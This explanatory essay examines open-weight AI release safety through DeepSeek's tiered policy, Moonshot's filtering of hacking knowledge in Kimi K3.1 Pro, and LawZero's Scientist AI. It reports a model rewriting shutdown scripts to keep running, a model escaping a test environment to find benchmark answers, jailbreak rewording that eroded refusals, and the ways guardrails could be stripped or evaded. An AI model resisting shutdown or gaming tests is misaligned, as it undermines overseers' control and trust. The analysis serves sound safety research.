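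In each area DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the available safeguards can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Whether the safeguards are enough depends on how people will get the model, so DeepSeek requires separate approvals for the hosted service and for the weights, and a model could be approved for the first but not the second. If DeepSeek plans to publish a model's weights, it tests the model with the service's filters switched off.

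DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading hosted models. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) notes that DeepSeek makes this comparison separately for each area and ignores the overall ranking. This is sensible because a model with mediocre average scores may still be the best available at hacking.

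| Tier | How the model compares in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but weaker than the leading hosted models | An analysis against red lines, mitigation measures, a test without filters, consideration of a phased release, and approval by the ethics committee |
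| L3 | At least equal to the leading hosted models | An analysis showing a documented safety margin below the red lines, and approval by the ethics committee |

A red line is a level of danger that DeepSeek regards as unacceptable. ChinaTechNews reports that the policy refers to red-line categories from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits. The size of the margin required at L3 could therefore depend on who makes the judgement.

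If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek will not go ahead with the release. It may instead pause the release, switch to a different version of the model, or remove the dangerous abilities, according to Phoenix's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

The ethics committee that approves L2 and L3 releases is internal. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, the committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek also promises to keep the people who test a model independent of those who release it. But some committee members will come from teams that want the model released, and no outsider can block the committee's decision.

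With each model, DeepSeek plans to publish a summary of the test results, its main conclusions and its reasons for the release. It does not promise to publish the full analysis behind an L3 safety margin, and it keeps the record of that margin internal. Another company therefore could not check whether the margin was real, and might assume that DeepSeek had been lenient and lower its own standards in response.

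The test without filters is also milder than OpenAI's. Switching off a provider's filters shows how a model behaves when someone downloads it and runs it unchanged, which is what a careless company would probably do. A malicious person would also remove the trained refusals, or fine-tune the model to be better at a dangerous task. Coverage of the policy doesn't describe a test like that. If DeepSeek doesn't run one, its comparisons could understate what people will be able to do with the weights.

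### An outside evaluation of a DeepSeek model

A week before the policy appeared, Concordia AI published *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which shows how much a provider's filters can matter. Concordia AI tested one of DeepSeek's recent models with and without these filters, and compared it with an earlier version, the open-weight models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, and OpenAI's hosted GPT-5.6 Sol. DeepSeek commissioned the work and paid a fee agreed in advance, but had no say in the design or findings.

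The model's dangerous abilities were below those of the best open-weight and hosted models in every area. It could help people find and exploit software flaws, but it could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. On some biology tests it scored above experts or other human comparison groups, and it might help users troubleshoot laboratory work or interpret DNA sequences. These biology skills are useful in medicine but could also help someone make a weapon.

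Its safeguards were weaker than these results might suggest. When testers kept rewording their requests to get past its refusals, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. The provider's filters restored 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology. With the filters on, the model was at least as safe as the comparable open-weight models in the test.

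Some of the risk came from the model's own behaviour. In tests where someone was about to shut it down, the model without filters rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of the relevant cases to keep itself running. With filters the figure was 12%. This matters most for careless actors, because a firm that runs the model on its own servers to manage other software could face this behaviour without having altered the model, and might not know that the hosted service had been blocking most of it.

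The 40% figure should be read with some caution because Concordia AI found that the model often identified standard tests of this kind as tests, which it warns makes the results harder to interpret. A model that can identify tests may behave differently in real use. The testers also worked through an interface and did not change the weights, so the results do not estimate how harmful someone could make the model.

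Under the new policy this model would apparently have been in L1 in every area, because a stronger open-weight model existed in each. DeepSeek could therefore have published the weights without a red-line analysis or a committee vote, despite the biology scores and the rewritten shutdown scripts. The policy may restrict DeepSeek very little while it trails other open-weight developers. It would begin to restrict DeepSeek more if the company caught up, which is also when it would lose the most by holding back its weights.

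### Ten small steps

The small increases in risk that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns about can add up even when every developer assesses its own release.

Suppose models are scored from 0 to 100 on how much they help with cyberattacks. The best open-weight model scores 40 and the best hosted model scores 60. Experts agree that nobody should publish the weights of a model that scores above 62. Ten developers then release open-weight models one after another, and each model scores 3 points higher than the best open-weight model before it. The best hosted model also improves by 3 points between each release and the next.

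| Release | Its score | Added to the best public model | Added since the start | Best hosted model | Tier under DeepSeek's policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 43 | 3 | 3 | 60 | L2 |
| 4th | 52 | 3 | 12 | 69 | L2 |
| 7th | 61 | 3 | 21 | 78 | L2 |
| 8th | 64 | 3 | 24 | 81 | L2 |
| 10th | 70 | 3 | 30 | 87 | L2 |

Each developer can truthfully report that it added only 3 points, but together the ten releases raised the score from 40 to 70, and the eighth crossed the limit. If each developer assessed only its own step, nobody assessed the full 30-point increase. A single release that added 30 points would have caused alarm, though the total increase is the same.

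DeepSeek's L3 is the tier most likely to catch this, because it requires a margin below a red line however small the step is. But none of the ten models reaches L3, because the hosted models keep improving too and the open ones never catch up with them. If the best hosted model had stayed at 60, the seventh release, which scores 61, would have been in L3, and its developer would have had to argue that one point below the red line was a sufficient margin.

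An L2 review might stop the eighth release. It requires a red-line analysis, and a committee that applied a fixed red line would see that 64 is above 62. But DeepSeek requires a documented safety margin only at L3, so an L2 decision depends more on the committee's judgement of the remaining risk. A committee that focused on the 3 points the release adds could approve it.

L1 would not catch the problem. Suppose an eleventh developer's model scores 68. That is above the limit of 62 but below the 70 that is already public, so the model needs only the ordinary assessment. Because the tier depends on what others have published, one developer that publishes a dangerous model without testing it can move everyone else's next model from L2 to L1.

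DeepSeek seems aware of the problem. Cheng (2026) reports in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* that DeepSeek requires each risk estimate to record the model's cumulative contribution to a risk as well as its marginal contribution. This is useful because someone at the company at least has to look at the total. Its effect depends on the starting date for the total and on whether a high total can stop a release. The tiers use only the comparison with current models.

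Equal gains in a test score may also lead to very unequal increases in harm. Suppose an attack has ten stages that must all succeed, and a model gets each stage right 80% of the time. The whole attack then works about 11% of the time (0.8^10 ≈ 0.107). Raising the reliability of each stage to 83% lifts the success rate to about 16%. If the reliability is already 92%, the same 3-point gain lifts the success rate from 43% to 60%. A developer late in a sequence of releases may therefore add far more danger than an early one, even though both report the same small improvement.

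### Fixed limits, and models that are already public

Defenders of marginal risk could reply that developers can add a fixed limit. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, comparing the altered model with both its own High threshold and other open-weight models. In the invented example, a rule against publishing anything above 62 would allow the first seven releases and stop the eighth, however small its increase over the seventh. Measuring from a fixed date has a similar effect. If the baseline were the tools of 2021, the assessment of the tenth model would count all the help it gives beyond those tools, including any help the nine earlier models already gave.

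Deciding where to set the limit is difficult. Nobody can show by experiment which test score corresponds to a real catastrophe, and a model may score well on a biology exam without helping anyone in a laboratory. A limit set too low would keep useful models from researchers and small companies without improving safety, while one set too high would fail to stop a dangerous release. Developers can also move a limit as their models approach it, and some companies' rules allow them to relax their safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without such safeguards.

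A different reply is that refusing to publish a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is already available. This is largely right for the eleventh developer, whose model scores 68, because attackers can already download one that scores 70. Keeping the weaker model private would deprive honest users of it and barely hinder attackers. A fixed limit set without regard to public models would sometimes forbid releases that do almost no additional harm.

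But two models with similar scores are not always equally useful to an attacker. The strongest open-weight model may be too large for most people to run. Kimi K3 needs expensive hardware, whereas the smaller gpt-oss can run on a good laptop. A small model that is somewhat weaker than the public leader could therefore reach far more people, including careless ones. DeepSeek's tiers would still put such a model in L1, because they compare only what models can do, not how cheaply people can use them. A better comparison would be with the strongest model that the same people could run.

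The reply also doesn't help a developer whose model is better than anything already public. That developer can only argue that a rival will soon publish something just as good. Sometimes this is true, and withholding the model would delay attackers by only a few weeks. Even a few weeks can help if software companies use them to fix the flaws that the model can find. Each of the ten developers in the example could also have made the same argument about the next one. If all of them believed it, they would all publish, and their doing so would make the prediction true.

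A fixed limit cannot prevent this if only some developers accept it. In the example, if the eighth developer kept its model private and the ninth published one with the same score a month later, the eighth would have lost customers for a month's delay. The eighth has much more reason to hold back if it can expect the ninth to do the same, through either an agreement between companies or state rules.

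## Removing dangerous knowledge before release: Kimi K3.1 Pro

If a new model looks too dangerous to publish, its developer can also change it. The Beijing company Moonshot AI did this in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3. The company left material about cyberattacks out of part of the training and then published the weights.

Removing a model's refusals exposes any dangerous knowledge the model has learned but, as Tse and colleagues point out, nobody can reactivate an ability it never had. Someone would have to teach the model that ability, which takes suitable material, computing power and some expertise.

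### An experiment with biology

The best evidence that this can work comes from *Deep Ignorance* by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), who trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They trained one on ordinary data and the others on the same data with text related to biological weapons filtered out. Most research on safeguards starts from a finished model, whose makers have already chosen its training data.

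The filter had two steps. First, a program compared each document with a list of specialist terms and kept those with fewer than two matches, about 92% of the total. A small language model then judged whether each remaining document was about dangerous biology or something harmless. This step used less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The strictest version of the filter skipped the second step and removed every document with two or more listed terms. These made up 8 to 9% of the documents and included a lot of harmless science.

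The team tested what the models had learned with multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology and genetic engineering. The questions cover knowledge that is close to weapons work but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, so the team also ran a harder version that did not show the models the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version. The team found no loss of general knowledge, reading comprehension or common sense in the filtered models.

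The filtered models also resisted tampering. The team fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million words and word fragments of the kind of text that had been filtered out, and the models still recovered little of the dangerous knowledge. Defences added after training failed after less than a tenth as much fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles restored none of the knowledge, though it quickly undid one of the other defences. A careless company that adapts a filtered model to its own documents is therefore unlikely to bring the knowledge back by accident.

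A determined group could go further than the team did. The 10,000-step run took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, but O'Brien and colleagues expect the training material to be the bigger obstacle. They borrowed their data sets and questions from a project that cost more than $200,000, and they estimate that a malicious group might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help. Those requirements would stop a lone amateur but probably not a state laboratory.

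The filter gave no protection when the missing facts were in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. The filtered and unfiltered models all did well when they had the relevant summary with each question. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's processing of dangerous topics, prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both supplied text and fine-tuning.

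O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right paper could also read it without a model's help. This is fair for a single summary and a small model, but less convincing for a strong model that can search hundreds of papers, explain them to a beginner and work out which parts matter.

Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. When other researchers removed rude and hateful text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to prompt into producing such text than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, so a filter can catch most of them, while a model can produce abuse without any precise knowledge. Hacking falls between the two, because it involves some specialised facts, but much of it is a skill that a model can practise on ordinary programs.

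### What Moonshot removed

Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Much of this was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot saw the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rise steadily as this training increased, though nobody had set out to teach it to hack.

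Moonshot traced the increase to security-related text in a middle stage of training and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. For the open-weight release, it removed both but kept the general programming tasks.

In the biology experiment, O'Brien and colleagues filtered all of their models' training data. K3.1 Pro, however, builds on K3, which could already write some working attacks. Moonshot's filter could therefore limit what the new model learned beyond K3, but could not remove the knowledge carried over from K3.

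Moonshot measured the effect with its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. The model gets the program, its source code and a short hint. It then has three attempts to make the program run code the attacker chooses, with the usual protections switched on. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores for K3 and a rival model.

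| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The filter reduced the new model's gain over K3 from 57.2 points to 47.7, a loss of about a sixth. The published model still solves well over twice as many tasks as K3.

When scores are near the top of a test, a modest drop can mean a large relative increase in failures. Here, the share of tasks that the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. But an attacker can make up for a lower success rate by trying again. If every task were equally hard and each attempt independent, solving 90.5% of tasks within three attempts would mean succeeding about 54% of the time on each attempt, because 1 − 0.46³ ≈ 0.90. The filtered model would succeed about 43% of the time on each attempt, so it would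 solve about 89% of the tasks within four attempts and about 94% within five. Real tasks vary in difficulty, and the model may never solve some of them however often it tries. For many of the others, an attacker may need only an extra attempt or two to make up for the filter.

The filter did more for Moonshot's stated aim of not advancing what freely available models can do. The unfiltered version would have beaten DeepSeek's model on this test, while the released version scored slightly below it. An attacker who wanted the strongest open model for this kind of work could already use DeepSeek's, so the release added less marginal risk than one might expect from a score of 81%.

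Moonshot probably had other reasons for restraint. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) places the announcement amid rising concern about AI-powered hacking. Constantin adds that K3 drew scrutiny in August after it escaped a closed test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online, and that the White House accused Moonshot in July of using banned Nvidia chips. The company was also unlikely to lose many customers by giving up a few points on a hacking test.

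How much the filter reduced the model's ability in ordinary programming is less clear, because Maier reports a comparison with and without the filter for hacking but not for other coding work. The released model was still very competitive. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical programming tasks, it scored 65.7%, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. On Moonshot's own test of long programming projects, it scored 61.2%, against 55.95% for K3. The unfiltered version may have been better still, and other developers would want to know by how much before copying the method.

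### Why most of the hacking skill survived

Moonshot's explanation for the rise in hacking skill does not fit its own numbers very well. If security text and security tasks had caused most of the rise, removing them should have eliminated most of it, but five-sixths remained.

The filter may have missed a lot of relevant material. Discussions of security are scattered through bug reports, programming manuals and comments in code, and many never mention an attack. K3 may also have learned more about attacks than it could use, and better reasoning may have let K3.1 Pro use that knowledge. Or ordinary programming practice may teach most of what an attacker needs. These explanations could all be partly true. To separate them, someone would have to train a large model from scratch without security material, which would be very expensive.

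A simple bug shows the overlap with ordinary programming. Suppose a program reserves space for 100 characters but never checks how much a user types. A longer entry overwrites memory that the program needs for something else, and the program crashes. To fix the crash, a programmer has to find the missing check and understand what the extra characters overwrite. An attacker has to do the same work before trying to use the crash to take control of the machine. A filter can remove texts about taking control, but removing texts about the earlier steps would make the model worse at programming.

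A model can also rediscover missing techniques by experiment. It can run a program, see it fail, change its approach and try again within seconds, and reinforcement learning on coding tasks rewards this persistence. Feedback in biology is much slower. Someone growing a virus needs a laboratory, may wait days for a result, and may not be able to tell why an experiment failed.

Attackers also tend to have the relevant facts already. Moonshot's test supplied the source code and a hint, much as O'Brien and colleagues supplied a paper's summary in the condition where their filter stopped helping. Moonshot's setup is fairly realistic, because much of the software on the internet has public source code, and security notices often describe where a flaw is. A filter that keeps general facts about attacks out of a model matters less when the target contains most of the information the model needs.

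Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities closely tied to useful ones, as hacking is to computer defence. Even in science the results are mixed. Filtering out a whole field seems to work, but filtering out a narrow topic within it often does not, perhaps because a model can infer what is missing from the surrounding material. They also cite a test in which one form of filtering did not work in OpenAI's gpt-oss.

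K3.1 Pro's size may also make filtering harder. It has 2.8 trillion weights, about 400 times as many as the models in the biology experiment. Larger models generally need fewer examples to learn something, so the few documents that slip past a filter could teach them more. Casper and colleagues say it is still unclear whether larger models need much more thorough filtering. It would be risky to assume that a filter that left a small model guessing about virology would do the same to K3.1 Pro.

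### What outside testers found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published an independent test of K3.1 Pro on 8 December 2026, nearly five weeks after the weights were released. Its testers had the model try to break into simulated company networks, which takes many more steps than exploiting a single flaw. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5, which Anthropic introduced in June and offers only under tight restrictions.

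Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that on a small company network, K3.1 Pro completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once, while Mythos 5 came close. Neither broke into the hardest network. These results show that the models are at a similar level, but there were too few attempts to tell whether either is better. The networks had no staff defending them, so a well-run company would be a harder target.

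Each successful attack cost about $42. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and the testers did not have to alter it or trick it into helping, so almost all of the published model's built-in protection against hacking had to come from the filter. Someone who downloaded a version without refusals would get little more help with hacking than the original gives.

AISI did not test the unfiltered version, so its results cannot show how much the filter achieved. They do limit how reassuring the filter can be, because the filtered model still matched one that Anthropic considers too risky to offer freely. The results are also a useful check on Moonshot's narrower test. NIST, the US standards agency, attached extra uncertainty to its estimate of K3's hacking ability because the estimate relied on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, all about writing attacks on software flaws. Moonshot's test covers much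 the same skill. A model could do well on it and still fail to find its way through a company's network, although K3.1 Pro could do both.

The filter does not seem to have lengthened the lead time much either. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights about five months after Mythos 5 arrived. In July, AISI had estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking by four to seven months. Without the filter, Moonshot might have narrowed the gap slightly more, but people who could not get access to Mythos 5 still obtained a comparable model within the usual time.

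This complicates Moonshot's defence, reported by Maier, that K3.1 Pro was still less advanced than hosted models that had been public for at least three months. The comparison is a good measure of how advanced K3.1 Pro is, but a weaker measure of what its release gave people whom the hosted models' providers would have refused.

### The cost to defenders

Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders, for example by checking old software that rarely gets a security review. A security team often writes a working attack on its own system to find out whether a flaw is serious enough to fix first. A filter that makes a model worse at writing attacks therefore also makes it less useful for this kind of testing.

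The loss may fall more heavily on defenders than on attackers. Suppose a program has ten flaws and Moonshot's scores are roughly the chances that each model finds any one of them. A defender who wants to find all ten would succeed 37% of the time with the unfiltered model (0.905¹⁰ ≈ 0.37) and 12% of the time with the filtered one (0.81¹⁰ ≈ 0.12). An attacker who needs only one flaw would almost certainly find one with either model. The example exaggerates the problem, because an attacker with the same model would tend to miss the same flaws as the defender. But an attacker with a stronger model would tend to find flaws the defender missed, and a defender using the filtered model would miss more of them.

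A developer could reduce this drawback by publishing the filtered weights and offering vetted security teams an unfiltered version as a hosted model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest something similar for biology, where a provider could give a filtered hosted model access to a library of sensitive material only when trusted users are using it. The library would make good use of the filter's main weakness, which is that it fails when someone supplies the missing facts.

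This arrangement would not help, for example, a hospital that cannot send its code or patient records to an outside company. The hospital would still have to make do with the filtered model.

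## A safe design that others could rebuild: LawZero's Scientist AI

Moonshot left some dangerous knowledge out of an otherwise conventional model, while LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, wants to build a model without goals of its own. In 2023, LawZero's founder, Yoshua Bengio, asked how anyone who learned to build safe AI could keep others from building dangerous AI. LawZero's planned system, Scientist AI, is a good case for studying that question because LawZero calls it safe by design and has published the theory before building the full system.

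According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. LawZero (2026) has since announced a commitment of up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany.

### How Scientist AI is meant to work

Companies train today's language models first to imitate human writing and then to give answers that earn approval or complete a task. Bengio thinks both stages can give a model goals that nobody chose. A model that imitates people may pick up their drive to survive, and one that learns to please them may learn to flatter or deceive. Scientist AI is meant to learn about people without imitating them. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares it to a psychologist who can study a sociopath without acting like one.

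Before training starts, software tags every statement in the data as either something a person said or a verified fact. Nearly everything people write goes into the first group, along with its author, source and date. The second group is for direct measurements, proven statements and the results of running computer programs. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give the example of the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards. The claim is false, but the training data would accurately record that the society made it.

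The model then learns to explain why people said what they said. The possible explanations must always include that the claim is true, and might also include that the author belongs to a group with a shared false belief. Training favours explanations that fit all the other data, so repetition alone should not make the model treat a claim as true.

A user can then ask how likely a statement is to be true, and the model answers with a probability. It learns the difference between "this is so" and "someone said this is so" from verified facts in mathematics and computing. LawZero expects the model to apply this distinction to subjects such as politics and psychology, where verified facts are scarce. Bengio and colleagues treat this as an assumption that experiments still have to confirm.

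LawZero also forbids rewarding the model for the effects of its answers, a rule it calls consequence invariance. Suppose a firm sells price forecasts, tries two versions of its model on customers for a month, and keeps the more accurate one. If traders act on the forecasts, a version that pushes prices towards its own predictions will look more accurate. If the firm repeated this process, it would gradually and unintentionally select for influence over the market. LawZero's rules exclude this kind of selection by requiring the model to train only on a fixed set of past data. The results of its forecasts can enter only as ordinary data in a later training run.

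A separate program, the guardrail, decides which of the predictor's answers to release. It uses the predictor to estimate how likely a particular harm is if the system gives an answer, compared with giving none. Suppose the odds of harm are 1 to 999 if the system doesn't answer and 1 to 99 if it does. Answering would raise the odds about tenfold, so a guardrail that allows at most a fivefold increase would withhold the answer. People have to set the limit and decide which harms count.

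### The July 2026 safety case

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* asks how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the odds of a serious harm above a set limit even with the guardrail in place. Its main result is a simple product:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R describes predictors before training, when their behaviour is random. Among those that fit the training goal equally well, some fraction would be dangerous. R is the largest such fraction at any level of fit, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this fraction. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. If C were a billion, the upper limit would be 100%, so the formula would give no useful information about the risk.

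Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. If a harmful plan had 20 steps and a faulty predictor had an independent one-in-ten chance of failing to warn about each step, it would give no warning at all for one in 10²⁰ such plans. Bengio and colleagues also expect C to be small, because training never rewards harmful effects and so does not select for the rare predictors that cause them.

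The proof shows that the chance is small if C and R are both small, but it does not show that they are. Nobody can measure either number for the full system until someone builds it. A real neural network's errors are also often related, so a predictor that has learned one false claim about a chemical might miss all 20 warnings for the same reason. The case for safety therefore depends mostly on whether training would leave C small.

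The design's safety also depends on how the builder works. The data and the model's starting assumptions must be neutral, meaning that nobody chose them to steer its answers towards some outcome. The builder must follow the rule against rewarding effects and train the model from scratch rather than adapt an existing language model. Bengio and colleagues concede that consequence invariance is hard to test or certify from a model's behaviour. If an unknown company sold something it called a Scientist AI, its customers could not confirm from the answers alone that the company had followed the rules.

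LawZero's announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), says the argument covers only the risk that the predictor develops hidden goals. It does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agents built on the predictor. The paper also excludes several other cases, including questions designed to fool the system, interacting groups of predictors, and data chosen to produce harmful answers. It measures safety against the best conclusions one could draw from the data, and those conclusions may be wrong if the data contain too little information about a hazard.

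### Turning a predictor into an agent

An agent is an AI system that takes actions to reach a goal. A good predictor never has to act, but someone could ask it how likely each of several actions is to achieve a goal and then carry out the likeliest one. The predictor would still have no goal of its own, but together with the person or program choosing the actions, it would behave much like an agent.

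In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, LawZero researchers Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) warn that bad actors could turn Scientist AI into an unguarded agent, perhaps for military or economic purposes, and that people could then lose control of it. They conclude that the design needs to be protected by guardrails, security measures and laws.

In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives careers advice, host Rob Wiblin mentioned the criticism that this conversion would be too easy. Bengio replied that LawZero plans to make the conversion itself, with protections. Its agent would estimate how likely an action is to achieve the user's goal and how likely it is to cause harm. Bengio wants to train both abilities in one network, so that the part choosing actions cannot learn to exploit weaknesses in the part checking them. But he said that someone who wanted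 AI to replace humanity "could just remove the guardrail".

Much of Scientist AI's protection against misuse may be easier to remove than an ordinary chatbot's refusals, which take fine-tuning or similar work to undo. In the published design, the predictor only estimates probabilities, and separate code decides whether to withhold an answer. Someone with the weights could leave that code out. The protection against the model having goals of its own is built in through training instead.

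The predictor's honesty does not prevent misuse either. A predictor that never deceives its user is more useful to a poisoner as well as to a doctor, which is the bad principal problem that Guest and colleagues described. A malicious builder could even keep the guardrail and redefine harm. For example, a dictatorship could set the guardrail to block any action that threatens the ruling party.

Today, however, anyone who wants an unguarded agent would find it easier to use an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which already acts as an agent. A predictor might be clumsy at practical tasks. Wiblin pointed out that language models had broad knowledge before they could reliably use a web page, and that teaching them to act took much more training. Bengio answered that Scientist AI could learn these skills from records of what other agents did and what happened next. That training would make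 it a better base for LawZero's safe agent, but also for any unsafe agent that someone else built from it.

Bengio also expects Scientist AI to reason better than ordinary models of the same size. If so, companies would have a reason to adopt it, but people who wanted to misuse it would also gain something they could not get from existing models. If it turned out weaker, releasing it would add little risk, but fewer companies would want it.

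### What the safety case cannot cover

The July 2026 result covers a predictor that its builder trained under certain conditions and runs behind a guardrail. It does not cover fine-tuned copies. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that even LawZero would lose the guarantee if it fine-tuned an existing model towards Scientist AI, though he thinks that model would probably still be safe enough to be useful. An outsider who fine-tuned a finished Scientist AI to win customers or make money would be training it for its effects, which the training rules forbid.

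A company that rebuilds the system could break the conditions by accident. The forecasting firm that keeps its more accurate version may believe this is good business practice. Another company might follow every rule in training but set the guardrail's limit too high because customers complain about withheld answers. Neither company would need to tamper with anything LawZero made, and both could truthfully advertise a design that LawZero had shown to be safe under certain conditions.

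How much LawZero's work helps such builders depends on what it releases. The theory is already public, but it describes what the tagging software must achieve without including a finished method, so anyone rebuilding the design would still have to do much of the engineering. Publishing the software would save work, and publishing trained weights would save nearly all of it.

| What LawZero releases | What a careless builder gains | What a malicious builder gains |
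|---|---|---|
| The theory | Rules that could prevent mistakes, and a label it may use without following them | An idea that still takes a great deal of money and skill to use |
| The software that tags the data | Correct tagging with less work | Less work, and a tool it could alter to present propaganda as fact |
| The weights | A working predictor that it may fine-tune or run without adequate checks | A working predictor with no need to run the guardrail |
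| Hosted access | A predictor behind LawZero's guardrail | Answers that pass the guardrail, and a chance to copy some of the model's abilities |

Propaganda is a risk because engineers would not check each fact. Bengio said that they could instead decide which whole databases count as verified. A government could choose to count data from its own statistics office or state news agency as verified. The predictor might then report the government's claims as true with high confidence, even if it was trained just as LawZero intended. The safety case does not cover such deliberately slanted data, though Bengio and colleagues think it would be difficult to choose data that made the predictor cause a particular harm.

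Bengio told 80,000 Hours that training a full-scale model from scratch would take billions of dollars. A lone fraudster could not afford that, and a state or large company with that much money could also build an ordinary agent using methods its engineers already know. The published theory therefore probably does little to speed up malicious builders. The weights of a strong, finished Scientist AI would help them much more, because they would not have to pay for the training.

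### Who would have to build first

LawZero's most immediate answer to dangerous AI is to use the predictor as a guardrail for other companies' agents. When an agent proposes an action, the predictor estimates the chance of harm, and the guardrail blocks the action if the risk is too high. LawZero would not have to build the strongest AI first, but the guardrail would have to be good enough to judge the agents of the day, and agent builders would have to be willing to install it. Careless companies might install it if doing so were cheap and easy, or if a law required it, but a criminal with an open-weight agent would not.

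The guardrail could also fail against an agent that someone trained to get past it. Bengio called a completely adversarial contest hopeless because no guardrail is perfect and a determined opponent will eventually find a gap. He thinks a specialised guardrail needs less computing power than the agent it monitors, but he roughly agreed with Wiblin that building an equally capable predictor alongside each agent would double the computing power required.

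LawZero's longer-term aim is to replace dangerous agents with safe ones built on the same principles. Bengio expects most companies to choose safety if they can have it without losing capability, and demonstrating that they can might also make governments more willing to regulate. This could greatly reduce carelessness, since many careless builders neglect safety only because their rivals do. But LawZero cannot train an agent of that size alone. A company, government or donor would have to fund one before unsafe agents became powerful enough to do irreversible damage, and Bengio said the agent "might take more years than months". He accepts that some bad actors would still choose unsafe agents.

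In 2025, Bengio and colleagues raised the possibility that a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, might protect humanity from a dangerous one. They were concerned that hostile actors might turn a non-agentic AI into a dangerous agent, and that treaties could not remove that risk entirely. The defenders would need their system in time, and it would have to be strong enough to stop an attacker who may need to succeed only once. Bengio and colleagues proposed using Scientist AI to help find out whether such a safe system is possible.

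This answer is hard to reconcile with publishing everything. If the defenders released the weights of their best predictor, an attacker could start from the same model, and the defenders would lose part of their lead. They might still win, but because of greater computing power or better preparation rather than their safer design.

Bengio also wants a coalition of governments to control the most advanced systems. Its members would sign a treaty to develop AI safely, share the benefits, and not use it to dominate one another. They would check one another's compliance rather than rely on trust. Bengio argued that if ten governments made decisions together, one that turned bad could not easily take control. He would start with democracies and later invite the rest of the world. He now thinks an AI-supported dictatorship is probably more likely than an accidental loss of control, because he sees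 a technical solution only to loss of control.

Wiblin objected that the coalition might oppress countries outside it, that one member might seize control, or that the members' leaders might all turn on their own citizens. He added that a company at least has no army. Bengio answered that the founding agreement would need clear commitments, but did not claim it would certainly work.

The coalition would also have to include the countries where the strongest AI is being built, or overtake them. Bengio hopes that a group of middle powers such as Canada could get ahead with a different, safer method. Even if they did not lead, they could use safety technology to bargain with the United States and China. But they would have little to bargain with if LawZero had already given the technology to everyone, and keeping it secret would deny it to the careless companies that most need it. LawZero has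 published its theory, which suggests that so far it cares more about persuading others to adopt the method than about keeping a lead.

### Plans for release and the experiments so far

LawZero does not compete with AI companies for customers, but the rivalry between those companies has shaped its plans. Bengio said the leading companies have enough money to try a new method, but competing with each other leaves them little attention to give it. LawZero is therefore starting with the guardrail, which a company can add to an existing system without changing how it trains its models.

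Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero's near-term plan is to release the software that tags the data, followed by a guardrail that is either small or made by fine-tuning an existing open-weight model. He did not say whether the guardrail would be downloadable or available only as a hosted service. Companies could use a downloaded guardrail without sending private data to LawZero, but an attacker could also test an agent against it in private until something got past it.

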